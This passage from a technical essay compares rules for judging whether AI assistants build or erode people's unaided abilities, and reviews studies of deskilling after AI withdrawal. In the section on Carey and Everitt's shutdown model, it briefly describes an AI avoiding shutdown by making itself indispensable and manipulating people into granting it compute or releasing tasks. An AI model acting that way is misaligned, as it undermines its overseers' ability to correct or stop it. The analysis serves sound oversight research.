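To give ordinary help some credit, we could rank by unaided empowerment first and use assisted empowerment to break ties. Having the interpreter then ranks above having no assistant, because the newcomer has 2 bits unaided either way and more with help. The woman's device also gets credit. But the tie-breaker matters only when the unaided scores are exactly equal. If an assistant could spend an hour on either a lesson worth 0.01 bit or translating for an urgent permit, it would always have to give the lesson.

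Exact ties would also be rare with estimated scores, so a practical version of the rule would treat small differences as ties. The slow erosion of 0.05 bit a month described earlier could then count as a tie every month. If assisted empowerment rose slightly each month, the rule would rate every month above the one before, but a direct comparison after two years would rate the first month above the last. The ranking would therefore be circular, and the verdict would depend on how often the auditor checked.

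### A floor at the never-assisted level

A less drastic rule is to maximise assisted empowerment, provided that the person can do at least as much alone as if the assistant had never been there:

$$\text{maximise } \mathcal{E}_{\text{assisted}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{E}_{\text{unaided}} \ge \mathcal{E}_{\text{never}}$$

This rule allows reliance but not dependence. After the first month, the floor is 2 bits. The interpreter meets it exactly, the teacher exceeds it and the gatekeeper falls below it. The interpreter has a higher assisted score than the teacher, 4 bits against 3, so the rule picks the interpreter. After a year the interpreter fails, because its client has 1 bit alone but would have had 3 without ever having the interpreter. Only the teacher, whose pupil has 4 bits both with and without help, then qualifies.

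The rule doesn't imply that the client should dismiss the interpreter after a year, since that would reduce the number of offices they can handle from 16 to 2. No choice available on that day satisfies the floor, because nobody can restore the missing phrases overnight. It is better to use the rule at the start, to compare plans. An interpreter that stepped back often enough for its client to learn to handle 8 offices alone by the end of the year would meet the floor, and could still translate at the others.

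If the damage has already happened, the auditor could require the shortfall to shrink. Suppose the client now learns as fast as a newcomer without an assistant, at 4 offices a year. After one more year they can handle 6 offices, but the never-assisted newcomer would have reached 12, so the shortfall is 1 bit instead of 2. Closing the gap would take three and a half years of practice. An interpreter that also gave lessons could shorten that time.

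Another weakness of the rule is that an assistant can use up a surplus it created earlier. After a year, the teacher's pupil has 4 bits alone and the floor is 3. If the teacher then signed an exclusive agreement with 8 of the 16 offices, the pupil would have 3 bits alone. The floor would still hold, although the pupil would have lost half of what they could do the day before. The surplus shrinks over time because the never-assisted newcomer would have kept learning, but the rule doesn't protect whatever surplus remains, even though most people would say that the pupil's knowledge belongs to the pupil, whoever taught it.

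Raising the floor to the highest level the person has ever reached could fix this, but it would discourage teaching. Every lesson would raise the standard the teacher had to maintain, and ordinary forgetting would count against the teacher, so giving no lessons would be safer.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a floor based on the present. In an appendix, they consider a robot that helps its current user but may take an action $a_r$ in state $s$ only if

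$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim s,\,a_r}\left[-2^{-L(s')}\right] \ge \frac{-2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

where $L$ is the long-term power of everyone affected, $P$ is their power now, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the measure favours steady power over time. The right-hand side is the value of keeping power at today's level for ever. This floor would protect what a pupil has learned, since it rises with the pupil's power. It also falls with the person's power, so the interpreter's client, down to 1 bit after a year, would get a floor of only 1 bit. (That assumes we apply it to unaided empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's $L$ and $P$ include the robot's help, so a gatekeeper that was sure to stay would pass.)

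It seems best to require of an assistant that the person's unaided score doesn't fall below the never-assisted level, and that over the coming months it doesn't fall by more than it would with the assistant idle. Comparing with an idle assistant would detect the teacher's agreement, and comparing with the never-assisted level would detect a slow loss that stays within the monthly tolerance.

Bits may also be the wrong unit for a floor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal attainment guarantees a minimum channel capacity, at least when no two of the goals can be attained at once. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of attaining either of two such goals must have at least 0.53 bits of capacity, the same as the messenger who errs one time in ten. But capacity doesn't guarantee goal attainment, as the messenger who always goes to the wrong office shows. A floor on goal attainment therefore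 also protects some capacity, while a person kept above a capacity floor may still be unable to get anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of their measures is a safe objective by itself.

### Five test cases

The following cases test whether a rule can tell harmful dependence from acceptable help. The numbers are invented or come from the town. The right verdicts are judgements that most people would probably share.

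- The gatekeeper has its exclusive agreement, as before.
- The communication aid is the paralysed woman's device, through which she can make 16 requests.
- In the chore case, a man hands his household accounts to an assistant, knowing that he will forget how to do them. He could otherwise have managed 8 tasks alone and can now manage 7, or 16 with help.
- In the device case, an assistant gives the newcomer a phrasebook for all 16 offices and leaves.
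- The slow loss of skill is that of the interpreter's client after a year.

A rule accepts the assistant if it rates the person's situation above the one they would be in if they had never had the assistant. Italics mark the verdicts that seem wrong.

| | Gatekeeper | Communication aid | Delegated chore | Device left behind | Slow loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted score | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
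| Unaided score | 0 | 0 | 2.81 | 4 | 1 |
| Never-assisted score | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Right verdict | reject | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.1$ | *accept* | accept | accept | accept | *accept* |
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.6$ | reject | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Gap penalty, $\lambda = 1.5$ | reject | *reject* | *reject* | accept | reject |
| Smaller of the two | reject | *tie* | *reject* | accept | reject |
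| Unaided first | reject | accept | *reject* | accept | reject |
| Never-assisted floor | reject | accept | *reject* | accept | reject |
| Soft minimum, $\xi = 1$ | reject | accept | accept | accept | reject |

The weighted sum with $w = 0.6$ gets all five right, but only because of the sizes of the numbers. With 64 offices, it would no longer reject the gatekeeper. The soft minimum would still reject that gatekeeper, so it is arguably the best single score here.

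The soft minimum accepts the chore because the man's loss is small, about 0.19 bits, not because he agreed to it. Suppose another man loses the same skill without noticing, because his assistant quietly took over the accounts. His three scores are the same as the first man's, so any rule that uses only these scores produces the same result for both men. If we think the man who chose to delegate has lost nothing that matters and the other has a complaint, we need to record the choice separately.

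One way is to let people release a task from the floor. If we remove the accounts from the list of outcomes, the man can do 7 tasks alone now and could have done the same 7 if he had never used the assistant, so his score meets the never-assisted floor. An assistant could then gain by talking people into releasing tasks, so a release should be easy to withdraw, and someone other than the assistant should ask for it. The man needs no release if he could relearn the accounts within the score's time horizon, because his unaided score already includes that eighth task.

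The device left behind passes every rule, as it should when it is a phrasebook. A second AI that translates at all 16 offices would also pass, because the scores would be the same. Whoever defines the unaided score has to decide whether to delete that AI, because no way of combining the scores afterwards can settle the question.

### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind the stepwise penalty for side effects, proposed a related test in 2020. An AI is *non-obstructive* if people with various goals do at least as well with the AI on as with it off. For every goal $g$ in some set $S$,

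$$V_g(\text{on}) \ge V_g(\text{off})$$

where $V_g$ is how well the person can expect to do if they pursue $g$. Turner offered it as a way to understand why we want AI systems that people can correct.

Testing each goal separately reveals harm that a total in bits would hide. The teacher whose newcomer learned 4 offices other than the ones they would have learned alone has a lasting effect of 0 bits, but obstructs the goal of reaching any office the newcomer would otherwise have learned. The test is strict enough that a teacher who covered 11 of the 12 unfamiliar offices would also fail if the newcomer would have learned the twelfth alone. Like goal-attainment capability, the test also detects the messenger who always goes to the wrong office without the newcomer's knowledge.

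However, non-obstruction makes the wrong comparison for detecting dependence. Both the interpreter and the gatekeeper take the newcomer to any of the 16 offices, so neither makes any office harder to reach, and both pass in the first month and after a year. In effect, the test checks whether the total gain is negative for any goal. It doesn't check what would happen if the AI later disappeared. The gatekeeper fails only if the set includes a goal such as dealing with the clerks in person, so whoever chooses the goals decides whether it passes.

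Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn the idea into a formal test with a slightly different comparison. In their model, an AI acts, a person may then ask it to shut down, and the AI acts again. Because the AI can change the world before it is shut down, "off" is closer to the assistant vanishing now than to its never having been there. This makes the test even easier for the gatekeeper, since its client can reach 16 offices if the gatekeeper continues and none if it shuts down.

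They prove that passing this test requires two conditions. The AI must be *obedient*, shutting down whenever the person asks. It must also ensure that the person is *vigilant*, asking for shutdown whenever the information they have implies that letting the AI continue would be worse than stopping it. An AI that meets both conditions is non-obstructive for every change in the person's goals that leaves their vigilance intact, and an AI that fails either condition is not. Suppose the gatekeeper shuts down on request and answers every question honestly. Its client is perfectly vigilant but never asks for shutdown, because it would leave them with nothing.

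Carey and Everitt recognise this loophole, in which an AI avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. To close it, they add a third condition, *caution*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{S=0}\right] \ge 0$$

Here $U_{S=0}$ is the person's utility if the AI shuts down, and zero is whatever level the designer treats as neutral. Their algorithm then maximises a reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. The condition on $U_{S=0}$ is the closest published one to the never-assisted floor. If we replace utility with unaided empowerment and set the neutral level at what the person would have had without the AI, the condition requires the floor to hold on average.

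In their model, shutdown has to include any subagents the AI has created. A gatekeeper that left a second AI to pass on requests would therefore not count as shut down, but it could leave a phrasebook, since a phrasebook isn't an agent.

Because the caution condition uses an average, a plan can meet it despite a large chance of leaving the newcomer with 0 bits. Suppose an assistant's plan has a 50 per cent chance of leaving the newcomer able to handle all 16 offices alone (4 bits) and a 50 per cent chance of leaving them able to handle only the enquiries desk (0 bits). The average is 2 bits, which meets the first month's floor. A designer could instead require a high probability, such as 95 per cent, that the newcomer has at least 2 bits.

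Caution also requires knowing the person's utility. Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who knew this utility could simply build an AI to maximise it, which would make the person's instructions much less useful. They suggest penalties for side effects as a possible substitute. Unaided empowerment could serve the same purpose because it can be computed without knowing what the person wants, but for the same reason it would also count useless options.

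An AI can meet all three conditions and still manipulate people in ways unrelated to shutdown. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might have no reason to shut it down, because on balance they would be better off. Similarly, an assistant could meet the conditions while talking its user into releasing one task after another from the floor, if its other help was valuable enough.

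## Measuring the baselines with real users

In the invented town, the unaided score follows from a list of the phrases the newcomer knows. Nobody has such a list for a real person. AI companies have records of people using their assistants, often millions of conversations. These records can help to estimate assisted empowerment, but they contain almost nothing about what the same people could do alone.

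### What usage records leave out

We estimate a channel from data by looking at what happened after each of the person's actions in each state. Estimating the unaided channel, $P(s' \mid s, a_H, \varnothing)$, requires cases in which the assistant was absent. Usage records contain no such cases, because they exist only when the assistant is present, so collecting more of them doesn't help. In the second month, the interpreter and the gatekeeper would leave identical records of requests and visits. Any formula that uses only these records must give both clients the same score, although their unaided scores are 2 bits and 0.

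Occasions when the person didn't ask for help are a poor substitute. The newcomer goes to the post office without the interpreter because they already know the phrases they need there, so their success is weak evidence of how they would manage alone at the hospital.

Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that usage data show tasks, patterns of interaction and outputs, but not whether people become more capable of working independently. One of Fan's examples is a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on the problems that AI could easily solve. Their results improved on unsupervised work but got worse on supervised tests of retention. The unsupervised results alone would have suggested that the students were improving.

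Users' estimates can be wrong too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a study of experienced programmers who believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. The most common severe problem, a potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships. Some people asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent them with little or no change.

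Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated. Among these, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't establish why. Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

None of these rates can be converted into an empowerment score. A transcript rarely shows what the user did next, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they couldn't track anyone's abilities over several months. Their definition of disempowerment also concerns what happens to people rather than what they can do, and it doesn't count every loss of skill.

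The biggest obstacle is that the transcripts don't show what would have happened without Claude. Someone who asked Claude to write every romantic message might otherwise have written good ones alone, asked a friend or sent nothing. Claude's effect on that person is different in each case, but the transcript is the same. Some users later regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, which suggests that it didn't express what they wanted to say, but their regret doesn't show whether they could have written a better one.

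### Observing people without the assistant

A *world model*, a learned model of the person and their surroundings, can simulate the assistant's absence. But if the model has learned only from assisted behaviour, its predictions about the unaided person depend on its designer's assumptions. Checking those predictions requires observing the person without the assistant some of the time.

Accidental outages remove the assistant at times users didn't choose. But an outage may be more likely when demand is high, and most outages are short. A client who expects the interpreter back after lunch will put off going to the hospital, even if they could have managed the visit without it. Other clients will switch to a phrase app, so their results reflect the ordinary-tool baseline. None of the studies below relies on an outage.

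Researchers can also take the assistant away deliberately and compare the people who lost it with people who never had it. If they assign people at random to three groups, they can approximate all three main scores on the same date:

| Group | Before the test | During the test | Score it approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the assistant | With assistant | With assistant | Assisted |
| Loses the assistant | With assistant | Without | Unaided |
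| Never has the assistant | Without | Without | Never assisted |

The difference between the first two groups corresponds to the reliance gap, and the difference between the last two corresponds to the lasting effect. The experiments in the next section compare the last two groups, so they measure lasting effects, though mostly over minutes or weeks.

### Experiments with a group that never had the assistant

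Fan describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students who practised with a tutor based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. Another group used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice results were 127 per cent better than those of students without AI, and the trial detected no deficit in the exam, though this doesn't prove that there was none. The model worked more like an interpreter in the first group and more like a teacher in the second.

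In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied a much shorter exposure. In their first experiment, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of these people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone. People who had lost the AI solved 57 per cent of these problems and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had never had it solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

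Liu and colleagues excluded people from this comparison if they solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with poor arithmetic could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. After all exclusions, 185 of the 191 people in the AI group remained but only 120 of the 163 in the other group, so the remaining people without AI may have been better at fractions to begin with.

A second experiment with 667 people fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the group without AI a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the AI did. The difference in solve rates was smaller, 71 per cent against 77, but still statistically significant. The difference in skip rates, 10 per cent against 7, was not statistically significant.

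In the second experiment's AI group, 61 per cent of people said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't show that asking for answers caused the lower score.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI help affects learning a new skill. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks and scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That difference is about 15 per cent of the total, although the paper gives 17 per cent.

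Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of the quiz so that syntax errors, which an AI query or web search can easily fix, would affect the scores less. To estimate what these programmers could do without the assistant, we would also want to know whether they could write a working program with Trio. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and according to Anthropic's own summary, the study doesn't settle whether the result predicts longer-term skill.

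Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect. They gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it, with ChatGPT available to about half of them. The students with access scored 6.3 percentage points (0.25 standard deviations) higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still ahead by 0.27 standard deviations. Of the students with access, 44 per cent had used AI to explain difficult concepts and only 16 per cent to draft text.

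Students with earlier AI access also broke the rules more often during the test, so some of their advantage could have come from help they weren't supposed to have, although two supervisors watched each room.

Fan also describes a trial, with only 120 participants, that waited longer before testing. On a surprise test 45 days later, students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than students who had used traditional methods. Together, these experiments don't support a general rule that AI use lowers unaided ability. The effect seems to depend partly on whether the AI does the work or explains it, but so far the best evidence for this comes from the trial with two kinds of tutor.

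### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Two hospital studies compare doctors with their own earlier performance instead of with a group that never had the assistant. In both, the assistant is software that highlights possible polyps (growths that can become cancerous) on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study covers 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The drop looks like a loss of skill, though differences in the patients or the season could explain some of it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The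 use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The software was still in routine use for other procedures, so this isn't quite a withdrawal study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a planned withdrawal in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The outcome was the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

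| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this probably reflects a change in their patients. Fewer patients in the last phase had inflammatory bowel disease, and in this study such patients were less likely to have polyps of that size. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times the odds at the start, with a plausible range from 0.79 to 1.34. The study therefore found no clear change, but it couldn't rule out a moderate gain or loss. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the removal.

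Both studies use the starting state as the baseline. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, and one might expect them to improve in that time even without the software. If so, a result of "no change" would hide some learning lost through using the software, as it does for the interpreter's client when we compare only with the day of arrival. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time on detection, which makes this less likely, but only a comparison with a group that never used the software could settle the question.

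Comparisons with earlier cohorts have a similar weakness. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of competitive programmers practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with AI use, but states that its tests don't establish AI as the cause.

### From task performance to empowerment

All these studies measure how well people perform particular tasks, not empowerment, so their results can't be read directly as channel capacities. In the fractions experiments, everyone could type any number into the answer box. If the outcome is the number on the screen, the two groups have the same capacity, even though one solves fewer problems. As with the forgotten door code, capacity includes correct answers that people wouldn't think of.

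Goal-attainment capability is closer to what these experiments measure, because a researcher who sets a problem gives the person a goal to pursue and can then record how often they succeed. Suppose each kind of fraction problem is a goal, and everyone has their group's average success rate. With Heitzig and Potham's exponent $\zeta = 2$, the lasting effect in the second experiment is

$$2\log_2\frac{0.71}{0.77} \approx -0.23 \text{ bits}$$

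The number of goals cancels out as long as it is the same for both groups. This conversion isn't in the paper. The result applies only to fraction problems attempted a few minutes after using an AI.

### People who won't work without the assistant

A withdrawal study can measure only people who agree to give up the assistant, and those who would struggle most without it have the strongest reason to refuse. Suppose 60 of 100 users could complete half of their tasks alone and the other 40 could complete a tenth. If the second group refuses to take part, the measured average would be 50 per cent instead of the true 34 per cent. The study would therefore overstate how much users can do alone.

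The same bias arises when participants choose their own tasks. A programmer who knows they will have to do some of next week's work without AI may bring only the easy jobs to the study and save the hard ones for later.

Other participants agree to work without AI but use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the no-AI group used it. In the second, about 25 per cent did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that participants followed the rules. If a quarter of a comparison group secretly uses AI and gets the same results as the AI group, a true difference of 20 points will be measured as 15.

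Refusal doesn't prove that someone is incapable. Many people would refuse to do their accounts without a calculator but could if they had to. An auditor shouldn't count refusers as failures, but shouldn't drop them either. In the example with 100 users, the auditor knows only that 60 people completed half of their tasks. The average completion rate is 30 per cent if the 40 refusers would have completed none of their tasks, and 70 per cent if they would have completed all of them. The auditor should report this whole range. Its width is a good reason to make a study easy to join and to ask refusers to do at least a short test.

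### A lower bound from interaction records

Once there are records from both normal use and a withdrawal, a result by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues lets us express them in bits. It uses *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happened. Goal revelation can never exceed empowerment, so any lower bound on goal revelation is also a lower bound on empowerment.

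The calculation divides the records into windows of equal length, with one goal per window from a list of $N$. It needs two averages. $\bar P$ is the share of windows in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing, and $\bar K$ is the average number of goals on the list that came true in a window, whether or not the person wanted them. If what happened had nothing to do with the person's goal, the success rate would be $\bar K/N$. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, when all goals are equally likely, goal revelation is at least

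$$d\left(\bar P \,\Big\|\, \frac{\bar K}{N}\right) = \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}$$

Suppose there are 16 goals and one comes true per window on average, so the chance rate is 1/16. If people with the assistant succeed 90 per cent of the time, the bound is 3.14 bits. If they succeed 30 per cent of the time during a withdrawal, it is 0.38 bits.

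Both figures are only minimums, so the 2.76-bit difference between them may not be the amount people lost. With 16 goals, revelation can be at most 4 bits, so the true value could be anywhere from 3.14 to 4 bits with the assistant and from 0.38 to 4 bits without it. Revelation without the assistant could therefore be anywhere from 3.62 bits lower to 0.86 bits higher than with it.

The town example shows how misleading the subtraction can be. Suppose the newcomer is equally likely to need any of the 16 offices. Without the interpreter, they reach the right office only if it is one of the 4 they can handle, and otherwise end up at the enquiries desk.

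| | Success rate | Lower bound | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the interpreter | 100% | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Without the interpreter | 25% | 0.26 bits | 0.99 bits | 2 bits |

Removing the interpreter lowers the bound by 3.74 bits, but the reliance gap is only 2 bits, because the bound is exact with the interpreter and far too low without it.

The auditor must also estimate $\bar K$ again for the withdrawal. If people who fail during the withdrawal attain no goal, $\bar K$ falls from 1 to 0.3, and the bound at 30 per cent success rises from 0.38 to 0.86 bits. The bound can be positive even when people never get what they want, because consistent failure also gives information about their goals. The auditor should therefore always report the success rate next to the bound.

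The calculation requires knowing which goal the person was pursuing and which goals on the list came true. Ordinary usage records rarely include this information, so someone has to record it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound to monitor systems but not to train them, because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

### A protocol for a withdrawal study

An auditor should choose the goals first, by asking people like the participants what they want to be able to do. Assigning these goals at random prevents participants from choosing only easy ones and makes all goals equally likely, as the bound requires. Some tasks should be new to the participants, to test whether they can apply what they know. Among 181 university students, scores were much higher on assignments that allowed AI than in supervised exams that didn't, but assignments and exams differ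 in too many other ways for the gap to be attributed to AI. Fan therefore recommends supervised tests that match the topics people have worked on.

The three groups in the table above are enough to measure the reliance gap and the lasting effect. A fourth group could lose the assistant but get an ordinary tool, specified by name and date, much as the comparison group in the trial by Hong and colleagues had the internet. The group that never has the assistant is the hardest to arrange because researchers must recruit it before the assistant is introduced. A company that introduces an assistant in stages could choose at random who gets it first.

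The groups have to be large. Fan advises planning for differences of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations when studying ordinary use. By the usual formula, a study needs about 390 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, and about 1,570 for a difference of 0.1. It needs more if people come from classes or teams whose members resemble each other. Shen and Tamkin had 26 people per group and planned for a difference of 0.85.

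The withdrawal should last as long as the score's horizon. If the unaided score covers one month, people need to go without the assistant for a month, and whatever they relearn in that time counts towards the score. A test of three fraction problems covers a horizon of a few minutes.

The auditor should test people several times during the month, for example on the first day, after a week and at the end. If people do poorly on the first day but recover quickly, they needed time to readjust, while poor results throughout suggest a more lasting loss of skill. The auditor should also decide whether to announce the withdrawal date. An unannounced withdrawal, like the one in the fractions experiments, shows what would happen if the AI failed suddenly. An announced one lets people prepare, as they could before the AI's scheduled retirement.

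Participants in an unannounced withdrawal still have to agree beforehand that it may happen during the study. They should be able to get the assistant back at any time without giving a reason, and the auditor should record when they do instead of deleting their results. Fan proposes that students be able to decline without academic penalty, and that researchers, not the teachers who grade them, control the data. An employer likewise shouldn't see which employees did badly without AI.

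Some assistants shouldn't be withdrawn. Taking away the paralysed woman's communication device for a month would be cruel and unnecessary, since her unaided score is known to be near 0. Withdrawing other assistants puts someone outside the study at risk, such as a patient whose doctor misses a polyp. In those cases, the auditor can use recorded or simulated cases, or have a second person check the work before it affects anybody.
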